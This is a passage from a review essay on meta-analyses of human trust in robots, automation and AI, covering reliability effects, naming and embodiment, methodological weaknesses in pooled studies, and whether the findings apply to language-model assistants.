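Yu's correction for unreliable questionnaires doesn't remove the problem, because it adjusts only for inconsistent answers. Someone who is generous on every question is consistent, so the correction counts that generosity as part of what the questionnaire is meant to measure.

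### Trust at different levels of reliability

*Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use* (Short, 2026) tested two levels of reliability in a more familiar setting. In the first experiment, 202 students used snowfall forecasts to decide whether a school should close. The school was supposed to close if at least six inches fell. Each fictional forecasting service made ten forecasts. One pointed to the wrong decision at 90% reliability, and three did at 70%.

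Students who had the more reliable forecasts ended up trusting them more, by 0.35 points on a six-point scale when they saw the forecast without the weather data behind it. This is a d of about .38 if the ratings had a standard deviation of about .93, as the same students' general trust in weather forecasts did. Ross's results predict a d of .73 for the same 20-point gap in reliability. The effect may be smaller for weather forecasts because most people have years of experience with them, and seeing ten more forecasts may not change their opinion much. Before students saw how much snow had fallen, their trust in each forecast was almost identical at the two levels of reliability.

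The students also underestimated the difference between the services, perceiving a gap of about 16 percentage points when the real gap was 20. Those with the 70% reliable service thought that about 32% of the forecasts had been wrong, close to the true 30%. Those with the 90% reliable service thought that about 16% had been wrong, compared with a true 10%.

In Short's experiment, as in Ross's, each aid had a fixed reliability. Trust can behave quite differently when reliability changes. *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* builds on an experiment in which 98 people judged whether each of 300 images contained slightly more blue or orange, with a recommendation from an aid for each image. The aid's reliability rose from 50% to 100% in steps of ten points for one group and fell from 100% to 50% for the other. Both groups received 75 wrong recommendations,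 mostly early for the first group and mostly late for the second.

Trust fell both in the group whose aid became less reliable and in the group whose aid became more reliable. A meta-analyst comparing the most and least reliable stages would therefore find that reliability raised trust in the first group and lowered it in the second. Yet people in the second group made more correct choices as the aid improved, so they were probably using its advice more effectively than their trust ratings suggest.

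A second experiment started 49 other people with an aid that was right 70% of the time. Their trust rose until the aid reached 100%, then levelled off. One interpretation is that people give up on an aid that starts out no better than chance, but trust one that starts out reasonably good more as it improves. The evidence for this is mixed, because during the first 50 images, people with the 70% aid trusted it less than people had trusted the 50% aid in the earlier experiment. Nobody told the participants which answers were right, and the images were split 51 to 49, so they may have had little idea how good the aid was.

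Telling people how they were doing apparently didn't solve this problem. *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence* reports a later experiment in which participants received immediate feedback. The aid's starting reliability affected their trust, but trust then fell whether the aid was improving or getting worse.

A possible reason is that failures lower trust more than successes raise it. *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists’ Trust* describes evidence for this, and also evidence that trust stabilizes as people get used to a system. If so, people can trust two equally accurate aids differently, depending on when the errors happened.

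The evidence is less clear that early failures damage trust more than late ones. In a driving experiment, *How Can I Trust You?*, trust fell by an average of 31% after an early failure and 35% after a late one. The researchers used percentages because trust had grown during the drive, so people who experienced a late failure had more trust to lose. The drop was about four percentage points larger after a late failure, with an interval of roughly −11 to 19, so the experiment can't rule out that either early or late failures do moderately more damage.

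Reliability figures also don't show which cases the machine gets wrong. Short points out that people may forgive a plausible error more readily than a catastrophic one. Forecasting four inches when six fall is a near miss, even if it leads to the wrong decision about the school, but forecasting two when eight fall would look absurd. All the errors that mattered in Short's first experiment were near misses of two inches, so they don't show how much trust a service would lose by getting an easy case wrong. People might have less trust in a service that made only obvious mistakes than in another with the same reliability, and a meta-analyst who recorded only the percentages would miss the reason.

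### How far the claim holds

There is good evidence that performance affects trust. The average effect is positive in surveys and experiments, for robots and AI, and in Yu's meta-analysis its interval is well above zero. In experiments that gave different people aids with different fixed levels of reliability, people trusted the more reliable aids more. The mechanism is also plausible, since people revise their opinion of a machine when they see it succeed or fail. The effect also fits Lee and See's definition of trust, since evidence that a machine works is evidence that it will help.

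Yu's experiments are evidence against putting performance first, because transparency had a larger average effect on trust than performance did. Being in the same room as people also increased trust in robots more than any factor classed as performance in 2011. Even a large change in reliability can have a modest effect. Students in Short's study followed about 90% of the recommendations from the more reliable forecasts and about 85% when there were three times as many errors.

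Performance may also be the wrong thing to measure for some kinds of trust. Everett, Claessens and colleagues argue in a review that trust in AI is about morality as well as performance. A patient may believe that a chatbot gives accurate medical advice but refuse to tell it about an illness because she suspects the company will sell the information. More accurate advice wouldn't remove her suspicion, and an experiment that measures only whether people trust a recommendation wouldn't detect it.

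The evidence therefore supports the narrower claim that people usually report more trust in a machine when they can see that it performs clearly better than another. In the two advice tasks that Ross and Short studied, a difference of 20 percentage points in reliability raised trust by roughly .4 to .7 standard deviations. In Yu's meta-analysis, beliefs about performance are more closely related to trust than any other factor, though partly because those beliefs are hard to tell apart from trust itself. Performance could still matter most where machines differ greatly in how well they work, but the pooled effects don't establish that it matters most in general.

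## Whether robots, automation and AI differ in what earns trust

The meta-analyses, read in order of publication, seem to show that people's characteristics matter little for trust in robots but more for trust in automation and AI. The results for context factors follow a less clear pattern.

| Meta-analysis | Human factors | Context factors |
|---|---|---|
| Robots (2011) | r = .09, d = −.02 | r = .11, d = .47 |
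| Automation (2016) | r = .16, g = .49 | too few effects to pool |
| Robots, updated (2021) | several significant | significant |
| AI (online in 2021) | significant | significant |

Several human factors also became significant for robots in *Evolving Trust in Robots* (third row), which is a reason to doubt that the type of machine explains the pattern. Larger samples or different coding could explain it instead.

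### Similar averages in larger samples

Yu's 2025 meta-analysis of trust in AI gives separate correlations for 16 human factors and five features of the AI. Averaging the correlations in each group, weighted by their number of effects, allows the sizes of the effects to be compared with the earlier averages.

| Factors | Robots (2011) | Automation (2016) | AI (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | .09 | .16 | .15 |
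| Machine | .24 | .41 | .28 |

The correlations between human factors and trust are almost identical for automation and AI, and both lie well inside the recalculated interval for robots (−.19 to .37). The correlations for machine factors differ more, but they also lie inside the interval for robots (−.08 to .56). These correlations are therefore not good evidence that human factors matter more for AI.

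The human average also depends on which traits researchers measured. In Yu's data, age, gender and education average .01, while attitudes to technology and to AI average .36. A sample with more attitude questionnaires would make human factors look more important, regardless of the type of machine.

Sample size could account for the change in significance. Suppose the true average correlation for human factors is .15 for every kind of machine, and studies vary as much as they did in 2011. A random-effects analysis of seven studies, the number Hancock and colleagues had, would then have only about an 18% chance of finding a significant average. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 50 studies.

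The gap is larger in the experiments (−.02 for robots and .49 for automation), but the robot figure comes from two studies and may be a misprint, so it is a poor basis for comparison.

Context factors are especially hard to compare because the result depends on which factors are coded as context. For AI, the average correlation is .03 if context means only the task's complexity, risk and uncertainty. It rises to .17 if social influence is included, and to .23 if context also includes two factors that Yu groups under the task: the similarity of person and AI, and whether an AI or a human does the work. The 2011 figure for robots, .11, is in the middle of this range, so an analyst could conclude from the same results that context matters more for AI than for robots, or less.

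### One machine in several categories

A self-driving car moves around like a robot, takes over a driver's task like other automation, and uses AI to recognise pedestrians. Li and colleagues use self-driving cars as an example when discussing automation and also list them among AI applications. They define automation as systems that follow fixed rules or human commands, and AI as systems that can handle uncertainty and new situations. But they also call AI a sophisticated form of automation.

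The meta-analyses don't fully separate robots, automation and AI either. Two of the five studies behind the 2011 correlation between robot performance and trust concerned automation. *Trust in Artificial Intelligence* includes robots and automated vehicles among its four uses of AI. Its references include papers on flight-deck automation and on people's tendency to see robots as human, although a reference list doesn't show which papers supplied data.

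The analyses may also have pooled some of the same studies. *Evolving Trust in Robots* cites eight of the studies from the 2011 analysis, and *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Trust in Automation* may have reused some of them too.

Overlap between samples tends to hide real differences. For example, a factor might correlate .40 with trust in robots and .20 with trust in automation. If 30% of each sample consists of the other kind of machine, the averages will be .34 and .26, so the difference will shrink from .20 to .08. Similar averages for robots, automation and AI therefore don't prove that people trust them for the same reasons.

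### What a fair comparison needs

A meta-analysis could avoid much of this trouble by coding all the studies under one scheme, assigning machines to categories by stated rules, and testing the type of machine as a moderator of one factor at a time. *Automated Versus Human Agents* (Gelbrich, Roschk and colleagues, 2025) came closer to this, with 943 effects from 327 studies of robots, chatbots and algorithms in marketing. It compared all three with human agents, but it pooled customers' responses in general, of which trust is only one. Comparing machines by how each fares against humans is also indirect. If robots do better against human staff than chatbots do, that may be because researchers gave robots easier jobs.

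Yu did test the form of AI as a moderator, but the striking figure for robots came from only three effects.

Experiments can compare robots, automation and AI directly if they hold the task and reliability constant. *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* can't isolate how the kind of planner affects trust, because the plans also differed in correctness, which was the main influence on trust.

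An experiment can show whether a factor matters more for one machine than for another only if it varies both the factor and the machine. For example, a robot and a screen could each give advice that is right either 70% or 90% of the time. If average trust rises from 4.0 to 5.0 for the robot and from 4.5 to 5.5 for the screen, people trust the screen more, but the higher accuracy raises trust by one point for both.

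Such an experiment would need about 1,400 people to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations between the effects of accuracy on trust in the two machines. It would need only about 350 to have the same chance of detecting a difference of that size in average trust between the machines.

### The same system under different names

Changing only a machine's name is the simplest way to hold everything else constant. In *Look! It’s a Computer Program! It’s an Algorithm! It’s AI!*, Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2022) had 622 people read a short story about an employee. In one version, a system used data on past breakdowns to assign the employee a machine part to check. In the other, the system judged the employee's performance from the content and tone of calls with customers. Within each version, only the decision-maker's name changed. Participants rated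 their trust in the decision from 1 to 7.

| Decision-maker | Trust in judging performance | Trust in assigning work | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | 2.48 | 4.94 | 2.46 |
| Automated system | 2.77 | 4.86 | 2.09 |
| Robot | 3.04 | 5.14 | 2.10 |
| Algorithm | 3.06 | 4.73 | 1.67 |
| Computer program | 2.66 | 5.28 | 2.62 |
| Sophisticated statistical model | 3.67 | 4.60 | 0.93 |
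| Human manager | 4.61 | 5.38 | 0.77 |

People trusted a system called a "robot" more than one called "artificial intelligence" to judge someone's performance, by .56 points (d = .42). But the task affected trust far more than the name did, changing it by more than two points whether the system was called "AI", an "automated system" or a "robot".

The last column gives the most direct evidence on whether a context factor matters more for one kind of machine. The effect of the task was about a third of a point smaller for "robot" than for "AI", with an interval of roughly −1.05 to .38. The result for "automated system" was almost the same. The experiment found no clear difference in the task's effect between these names, but it can't rule out a fairly large one.

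The task had a significantly smaller effect when the system was called a "sophisticated statistical model" than when it was called "AI", so a name can change how much a context factor matters. But "sophisticated" is a compliment, and without a comparison with a plain "statistical model", we can't tell how much that word contributed to the difference.

Langer and colleagues warn that what a system is called could determine whether a study replicates an earlier one. They repeated part of an experiment in which Lee had found no significant difference in trust between an algorithm and a human manager in assigning work. They got the same result when the system was called a "robot" or "computer program", but under the other four names, people trusted it significantly less than the human manager. One of those names was "algorithm", Lee's word, so wording can't explain that failure to replicate.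 The warning also rests partly on comparing significant results with non-significant ones. The direct difference in trust between "robot" and "AI" in this task was only .20 points, which chance could easily explain.

What a machine is called affects people's beliefs about it as well as their trust in it. In a separate experiment with 397 people, Langer and colleagues found that "artificial intelligence" seemed more humanlike than "robot" (2.39 compared with 1.90 on a five-point scale). The questions were mostly about having a mind, including intentions, beliefs and free will, whereas research on robots often treats a face or body as humanlike. A meta-analysis that pools "anthropomorphism" across robots and AI may therefore combine two different factors.

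The name given to a system can also affect whether people follow its advice. *The influence of terminology on use and preference in algorithmic systems* (Chacon, Montecino and colleagues, 2026) reports two preregistered studies, with 115 and 568 people. Participants were more likely to follow advice from an "algorithm" than from a "chatbot", both when predicting stock prices and when judging romantic attraction.

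Differences in wording could explain some conflicts between studies, but this needs checking in each case. *How Terminology Affects Users’ Responses to System Failures* compares two studies of hiring. In one, people preferred a human manager to an "algorithm", and in the other, they preferred "AI" to a human. The paper suggests that the wording played a substantial role. However, when Langer and colleagues asked about judging employees, which is closer to hiring than assigning repairs is, people trusted "AI" less than an "algorithm", the opposite of what we would expect if wording explained the difference.

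### The same agent with and without a body

Older research favours physical robots. *Multiple-agent promotion in a grocery store* cites a review which found that physical robots usually produced more favourable attitudes and behaviour than virtual agents. The three studies of presence in the 2011 meta-analysis had results in the same direction, with an average effect of .95.

More recent comparisons are less consistent. In the first experiment of *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, a physical robot and a virtual version of it had equivalent influence on how people identified threats and whether they decided to kill. The researchers suggest that the robot's very humanlike manner in both versions may have outweighed any effect of its physical presence.

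Dallas, Getachew and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Difference in Human Behavior Between Virtual and Real-World Human-Robot Teaming*, compared real robots with simulated ones. They had 28 people protect computer servers from hackers with the help of two patrolling robots. Half the participants walked around a university campus with real robots, and half moved through an on-screen copy of the campus at their own measured walking speed. The researchers report no significant difference in trust scores, although the groups differed significantly in workload and described different kinds of trust in interviews. With 14 people in each group, the experiment would miss an effect as large as .95 about a third of the time.

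Dallas and colleagues also describe earlier work by Wijnen and colleagues, in which people at first behaved less trustingly towards a virtual robot than towards a real one, but the difference disappeared with exposure. Many studies measure trust only once, so an advantage for physical robots that lasted only a few minutes would look permanent in them.

A physical setting can also lower trust. *Toward User-Mediated Self-Repair in Ubiquitous Robots Through Goal-Oriented Agentic AI* (2026) reports that people rated an AI agent lower on trust and competence when they connected real wires (4.87) than when they dragged and dropped wires online (5.74, d = .56). The real task was harder and seemed to carry a risk of electric shock, so the difference may have little to do with the agent. The effect sizes also look unreliable, because the paper gives a d of only .06 for a larger difference in social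 presence (4.09 compared with 5.55), which would require a standard deviation of about 24 points.

How an AI's form affects trust may depend on the setting. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, a systematic review, found that people generally trusted text more than voices or physical bodies in healthcare, possibly because patients worry more about surveillance. In casual settings, a physical body was associated with more trust. But the two healthcare papers share four authors and an institution, and none of the studies compared the same agent across settings.

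### Which differences hold up

The experiments show that a system's name can change how much people trust it and follow its advice. They don't show that reliability or personality matters more for one kind of machine than for another, because none varied those factors together with the machine or its name. A body may plausibly help in casual settings and hurt in clinical ones, but this is still only a suggestion.

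Human factors seem to matter more for trust in AI than for trust in robots, but this is probably due to larger samples and different choices of traits. The changes in context factors depend too much on coding to be evidence of a difference between machines. For a designer deciding whether a finding about robots applies to a chatbot, an experiment on the same factor in a similar task is a better guide than the word "robot" or "AI" in the title of a meta-analysis.

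## Weaknesses of the underlying studies and of the pooling

A meta-analysis can mislead because its studies share a weakness or because the analyst pools them badly. Adding more studies with the same weakness doesn't fix it. For example, experiments with nothing at stake are poor evidence of what people do when a machine could hurt them, however many are pooled. Analysts can often correct mistakes in the pooling if they have the original results.

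### How common the weaknesses are

Benk, Kerstan and colleagues (2023), in *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI*, collected 1,156 articles and examined in detail 128 of the most cited. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) covers 46 user studies of whether people's trust matches what a machine can do. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* covers 22 papers on whether people accept correct advice and reject wrong advice.

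*Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025), a meta-analysis of 440 effects, provides another useful count, a breakdown of study designs, in its online results (*Descriptive Statistics*). It examines whether consumers respond less favourably to AI than to people, which isn't quite trust, but the experiments are similar.

| Weakness | How common | Source |
|---|---|---|
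| Article reports a single study | 84% of 128 articles | Benk and colleagues |
| Trust measured only once | 69% of 128 articles | Benk and colleagues |
| | a third of 46 studies | *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* |
| Participants not experts | 67% of 46 studies | *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* |
| | 20 of 22 papers | *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* |
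| AI simulated by the researchers | 7 of 22 papers | *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* |
| Participants only read a text | 90% of 440 effects | *Descriptive Statistics* |
| No real incentives | 88% of 440 effects | *Descriptive Statistics* |
| Not a field study | 95% of 440 effects | *Descriptive Statistics* |

The two figures for studies that measured trust only once differ a lot, probably because researchers who study whether trust matches a machine's performance have more reason to track it over time.

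### Small samples, students and online workers

*Human-Like Robots and the Uncanny Valley* (Mara, Appel and Gnambs) combined 49 studies in which people rated robots, with 3,556 participants in all, or about 73 per study. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) describes an experiment of about this size, with 75 people whose average age was 23. Its researchers had calculated that 51 would be enough, but they assumed a large effect.

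Small samples make results noisy, but the average is biased only when studies are selected for their results. With 73 people in two equal groups, a difference has to reach about d = .47 to be statistically significant. If the true effect is .30, only about a quarter of such studies will reach significance, and their average effect will be about .60, twice the true value. A meta-analysis of only the significant studies would overestimate the effect by about as much, however many studies it included.

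The direction of the bias from the choice of participants is harder to determine. Outside automated driving, only three of the 46 user studies recruited experts, who may respond differently to a machine's errors. *The Effects of Interaction Conflicts, Levels of Automation, and Frequency of Automation* (2023) cites a comparison in which data from online workers were at least as reliable as data from university samples, but warns that online workers may be distracted or read instructions carelessly.

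Careless answers can shrink the effects found in experiments and inflate the correlations found in surveys. Suppose one participant in ten gives the same answer to every question, and the average and spread of these participants' answers match everyone else's. An experimental effect of .40 among the attentive participants shrinks to about .36, because the careless ones don't react to the machine. But a correlation of .20 between two questionnaires rises to .28, because each careless participant gives the same answer on both. This could add to the gap between surveys and experiments in the 2016 and 2025 meta-analyses.

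Online workers may also use AI differently. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined experiments on how well people perform tasks with generative AI and found that online workers gained less from it than other participants.

### One rating, imagined scenarios and low stakes

*Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study mostly of nurses, measured trust after each case. Ratings were .77 points lower when the AI's recommendation was wrong than when it was right, even before participants received feedback. Ratings also fell slightly from case to case. A single measurement at the end would have been higher or lower depending on whether the last recommendation was right. Measuring trust only once therefore adds noise, and it also adds bias if some conditions in an experiment end with a wrong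 recommendation more often than others.

Imagined scenarios probably exaggerate the effect of some factors. *In AI We Trust?* (2019) had online workers rate 128 scenarios, built from sentences about seven features of a decision process, including how transparent it was and how much was at stake. Some scenarios told the workers outright that a system was transparent, which users of a real system could overlook.

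The evidence for this bias is weaker than Zehnle and colleagues' abstract suggests. They write that effects shrink as studies become more realistic, but their online results don't show this consistently. The average effect was −.21, where a negative value means a less favourable response to AI than to people. The effect was weaker with real incentives (−.16, compared with −.22 without them) and when researchers measured behaviour (−.14, compared with −.23). It was stronger in field studies (−.25, compared with −.21) and when participants were given more than a text (−.26, compared with −.20). None of these four differences was statistically significant. The claim in the abstract may come from an analysis that combines them.

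Low stakes are also common outside the robot experiments that McKenna and colleagues pooled. Most of the 46 user studies included some risk, but in 46% of them participants stood to gain or lose points, and in 22% they could earn a bonus for good performance. Only one study used a task that was itself dangerous, taking apart vehicle batteries for recycling. *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?* (2022) considers points and small bonuses enough to measure trust, but warns against applying the results to high-stakes decisions.

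Experiments without consequences for participants may overstate how much people will depend on a machine. Such experiments could still correctly show which of two machines people trust more, if higher stakes lower trust in both equally. In an experiment by Pedersen and colleagues, participants rode in a simulated self-driving car and could take over whenever they liked. Those who believed that a crash would bring a small electric shock took over more often, and said they did so because they didn't trust the car. Law and Scheutz (2019) describe the experiment in *Trust*, their survey of 33 papers on trust in robots.

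### Missing statistics and unpublished results

McKenna et al. and Yu both had to leave out many articles that lacked the necessary statistics, which probably biased their averages upwards. If the 67 articles that Yu left out found effects half as large as the 104 in the meta-analysis, including them would lower Yu's averages by about a fifth.

Researchers can also choose which outcomes to emphasise. Benk and colleagues found that 56 of the 128 articles used no theoretical model of trust, and only six drew their hypotheses from one. Trust was often one of several outcomes, which gave researchers more chances of a false positive. In *Two Decades of Empirical Research on Trust in AI*, a summary of the review, Benk (2024) asks researchers to state when their work is exploratory.

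Some researchers already commit to their analyses in advance. Before running the large experiment described in *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025), the team registered its main analysis, with two outcomes: the average of five trust ratings and participants' willingness to share what they had read.

The usual tests for publication bias can't show how large it is. In Vaccaro and colleagues' comparison of people working with AI to people working alone, Egger's test found larger benefits in smaller experiments (p < .001), but trim and fill estimated that no experiments were missing. Yu's two checks disagreed about performance in the same way. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that trim and fill isn't conclusive. Small laboratory studies may also find larger effects because researchers set up stronger contrasts in them.

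Selective publication probably affects some factors more than others. An experiment on a robot's voice is harder to publish if the voice makes no difference, so the pooled effects of features that experimenters deliberately changed, such as reliability, wording and explanations, are most likely to be too high. The averages for age and gender should be less inflated, because researchers record both in almost every study and a significant difference in either direction is equally publishable.

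### Ten effects from one sample

A common mistake in pooling is to treat several results from the same people as if they came from different people. Suppose 50 participants meet either a friendly robot or a plain one, and each answers ten questions about trust. The analyst can compute ten effects. But if the more trusting people happen to meet the friendly robot, all ten effects will be too high together. If the errors in the ten effects correlate at .5, the number of independent effects that would carry the same information is

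10 / (1 + 9 × .5) = 1.8

If the ten effects average d = .30, treating them as independent gives a 95% interval of .12 to .48. The correct interval is −.11 to .71, which is more than twice as wide and includes zero. Asking more questions adds little information, because 100 effects correlated at .5 are less informative than two independent ones.

A correlation of .5 is realistic. It arises, for instance, whenever an experiment compares several groups with one control group of the same size. If the people in the control group happen to be unusually distrustful, every other group looks more trusting by comparison.

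Ignoring the overlap mainly makes intervals too narrow. It can also shift the average in either direction, because a study with ten effects counts ten times. Patton's correlations between trust and dependence averaged .15 when every correlation had equal weight, but .23 when every paper had equal weight.

Multilevel models deal with this by separately estimating how much effects vary within studies and between them. Zehnle and colleagues used one for their 440 effects from 172 studies and, after adjusting for overlapping participants, got a standard error of .038. A rough calculation from their published variances suggests that treating the effects as independent would have given about .024, making the confidence interval about a third narrower than it should be.

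### Rankings based on few or unlike studies

Ranking factors that each have only a few studies makes the top one look stronger than it is. Suppose ten factors all raise trust by .30, and each estimate has a standard error of .20. The largest of the ten estimates will average about .61, twice the true effect. The 2011 experimental estimate for performance came from two studies, and one of the significant results in the meta-analysis by Stower and colleagues came from a single study.

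Estimates from few studies can also lead meta-analyses to contradict each other. According to *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), people favour AI more when it is a physical robot than an algorithm. Zehnle and colleagues found the reverse, with a much more negative average effect for robots (−.83) than for algorithms (−.24), but their figure for robots comes from only 13 effects.

Averaging unlike manipulations creates a different problem. Law and Scheutz class these three experiments, among others, as studies of a robot's performance:

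- a robot gave an obviously wrong answer when people first met it
- a self-driving car drove aggressively near pedestrians
- a robot clearing a table took account of how much its partner trusted it

If the effects were .90, .30 and .00, their average of .40 would describe none of them. The average can be biased upward or downward, depending on which experiments are popular. Studies also differ in the outcomes they measure. *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare* cites a compilation of more than 300 definitions of trust, and Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, conclude that trust in AI "is not one thing".

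A prediction interval shows how much the results vary between studies. Zehnle and colleagues' meta-analysis found an average effect of −.21, a preference for humans over AI, with a confidence interval from −.29 to −.14. The prediction interval runs from −1.20 to .78, so if the true effects follow a normal distribution, about a third of them favour AI. Leaving out the prediction interval doesn't bias the average, but it makes the finding look far more general than it is, as the published 2011 intervals did.

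### One research group behind several meta-analyses

About one in six articles in Benk and colleagues' collection cites the 2011 meta-analysis, making it the second most cited work there after Lee and See's review. The same researchers and their collaborators also produced the 2016 work on automation, the 2021 update on robots and *Trust in Artificial Intelligence*. They have since pooled studies of trust between people. *Correction* (Hancock, Kessler and colleagues, 2025) replaced a wrong figure in that work, and its eight authors include at least one from each of the earlier meta-analyses.

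It is not improper for one group to produce several of these meta-analyses, and few other researchers had taken on the job. But a questionable choice, such as how to classify culture or treat minus signs, could carry over from one meta-analysis to the next, probably biasing the results towards agreement. Four results from one group are therefore weaker evidence than four from separate groups, and the meta-analyses by McKenna, Stower, Yu, and Atf and Lewis are useful outside checks despite their own faults.

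### Whether flawed pooling is better than none

A defender of these meta-analyses can reply that without them, people would pick the studies they like. The papers that Law and Scheutz surveyed would make this easy. In one experiment, people found a robot with a male voice more trustworthy. In another, the robot's gender made no difference. In a third, people trusted a robot of their own gender more, but only when there was little danger. A designer could cite whichever result suited the product. A meta-analyst has to state which studies qualify and include all of them, whatever they found.

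Pooled results can also be more stable than the individual studies. In 2024 Vaccaro and colleagues found that people with AI did better than people alone (g = .64), but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (g = −.23). Their 2026 analysis, with almost entirely different studies and newer AI, gave .53 and −.35.

This is a good defence of pooling, but not of precise rankings or narrow intervals. A pooled figure looks more authoritative than a single experiment, so its errors can spread further. The defence is strongest when the analysts publish every effect, as Hancock and colleagues did in their Army report, because other people can then find the mistakes.

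### What a better meta-analysis would do

*AutoAnalysis* is a good example of how to do a meta-analysis, although it deals with performance rather than trust. Vaccaro and colleagues preregistered their search, inclusion criteria, coding scheme and main analyses. They used a multilevel model for 1,955 effects from 420 papers, and they publish the data. AI agents search for new papers, extract the results and rerun the analysis on a schedule.

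The automation needs more checking. In samples of 30, a model from a different company agreed with 90% of the decisions on abstracts and 83% of those on full papers. It found no wrong mean, standard deviation or sample size in another 30 papers, but that result is compatible with errors in up to about 10% of papers. Vaccaro and colleagues also left out unpublished work and describe their comparisons of moderators as exploratory.

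Other recent work has some of the same strengths. Zehnle and colleagues published their data and code, used a multilevel model and reported a prediction interval. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) pooled the effects of warnings on trust in AI, using a model that accounted for shared control groups. It reported the effects in points on a 100-point scale, which are easier to interpret than standard deviations, but it pooled only its own two studies.

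Meta-analysts of trust should also decide in advance which factors count as human, system or context factors, which direction of effect is positive, and which moderators they will test. Otherwise they can choose, even unintentionally, the grouping that gives the clearest result. For each experiment they should record how much the conditions differed (for example, 75% versus 95% reliability) and what participants stood to lose.

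Pooling behavioural outcomes also requires care, because researchers measure behaviour in several ways. Some count how often people agree with the AI, and others count how often they switch to its answer. Agreement alone can mislead, because a person may have already reached the same answer without the AI. Most of the papers in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* used a multi-step procedure, which lets researchers record a person's own answer before showing the advice. A meta-analysis could use such experiments to pool how often people switched to right advice separately from how often they switched to wrong advice.

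## Whether the findings apply to language-model assistants

Most of the machines in the older studies did one job. Ross's aids spotted terrorists in video feeds, and Short's services forecast snow. A language-model assistant such as ChatGPT may translate a letter, explain a tax rule and comfort someone after a bad day within an hour. Even a faultless meta-analysis of the older machines would apply to language-model assistants only if people come to trust both in similar ways.

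### What is different about these assistants

A researcher can set an alarm to be right 90% of the time, but a language-model assistant has no single reliability figure. Suppose an assistant is right about 98% of translations and 70% of local bus times. Someone who asks for nine translations for every bus time gets right answers about 95% of the time, while someone who asks for equal numbers gets them 84% of the time. A user can't tell from either average how far to trust the next answer. Resolution, Lee and See's term for how precisely a person's trust reflects differences in capability, therefore matters more here than in experiments with a single task.

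The errors are also harder to notice. People find out if a fire alarm stays silent during a fire, but an invented court case can read just like a real one. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a qualitative study of 192 people in German-speaking countries, describes such "hallucinations" as factually wrong but plausibly worded. It cites a global study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne, in which 66% of employees relied on a language model's output without checking it for accuracy.

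Experience with an assistant is also a less dependable guide, because the same question can produce different answers on different days and a new release may have different strengths from the version a user has learned to work with. *Research on factors affecting trust formation of generative AI agents* describes evidence that users with some technical knowledge often misunderstand how these systems work and write prompts as if to a person.

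People choose whether to use an assistant, whereas experimenters usually assign participants a machine. De Duro, Veltri and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Identifying Factors of Individuals' Trust in Large Language Models*, surveyed 1,000 people in the United States. The 521 who had used a language model trusted language models more than the others did. A survey of users alone would therefore miss many of the most distrustful people, which tends to weaken any correlation with trust.

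### Meta-analyses of chatbots and assistants

*A Meta-Analysis of Key Influencing Factors and Their Effects on User Trust* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) pooled 106 effects from 65 articles, with 44,803 participants in total, on assistants that could converse in text or speech. This table shows the average correlations with trust. It gives separate figures only where the researchers found a significant difference between Eastern and Western cultures, or between practical uses such as finance and uses for enjoyment.

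| Factor | All | Eastern | Western | Practical | Enjoyment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social influence | .45 | | | | |
| Social presence (a sense of dealing with someone) | .44 | .45 | .17 | | |
| Performance | .43 | .49 | .23 | .58 | .29 |
| Perceived usefulness | .42 | .69 | .23 | | |
| Perceived ease of use | .32 | | | | |
| Anthropomorphism | .28 | .35 | .18 | .16 | .35 |
| Perceived risk | −.34 | | | | |
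| Intention to use the assistant | .41 | .56 | .33 | .49 | .29 |

Zhang and colleagues don't report how many of the assistants were language models. They covered articles from 2015 to July 2024. Most of that period was before ChatGPT, so many of the studies probably dealt with older chatbots and voice assistants. The chatbots in *Trust in Artificial Intelligence* were older still. The averages are therefore better evidence about conversational machines in general than about language models.

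Converting some of the results adds another problem. When an article gave a regression coefficient β instead of a correlation, the researchers used r = .98β + .05, or .98β − .05 if β was negative. A coefficient of .30 becomes a correlation of .34, and a coefficient of zero becomes .05, so the formula exaggerates weak effects. β also depends on which other factors the original researchers included in their model.

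The average for anthropomorphism is close to the .32 that Yu found for AI of all kinds. The average for performance is much higher than Yu's .24. But many of the pooled articles used structural equation models, which researchers usually fit to questionnaire answers, so Yu's figure for surveys, .36, is a fairer comparison.

For language models, the most interesting result is that performance mattered more than anthropomorphism in practical uses, but slightly less in uses for enjoyment. However, the grouping is crude. Zhang and colleagues count retail and household assistants as enjoyable, although people also use them to compare products or check the weather. People can use a language-model assistant for both purposes in a single conversation, and the meta-analysis doesn't show whether their standards would change partway through.

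The cultural differences are less certain. In *Bridging the trust gap*, Gupta and Chauhan (2026) pooled 40 English-language publications on chatbots from up to December 2024. Like Zhang and colleagues, they found that anthropomorphism influenced trust more in Eastern cultures. But they found that usefulness mattered more in Western cultures, whereas Zhang and colleagues found that it correlated far more strongly with trust in Eastern ones (.69 compared with .23). The language of the articles is unlikely to explain this difference, because only three of the 65 articles in Zhang and colleagues' meta-analysis were in Chinese.

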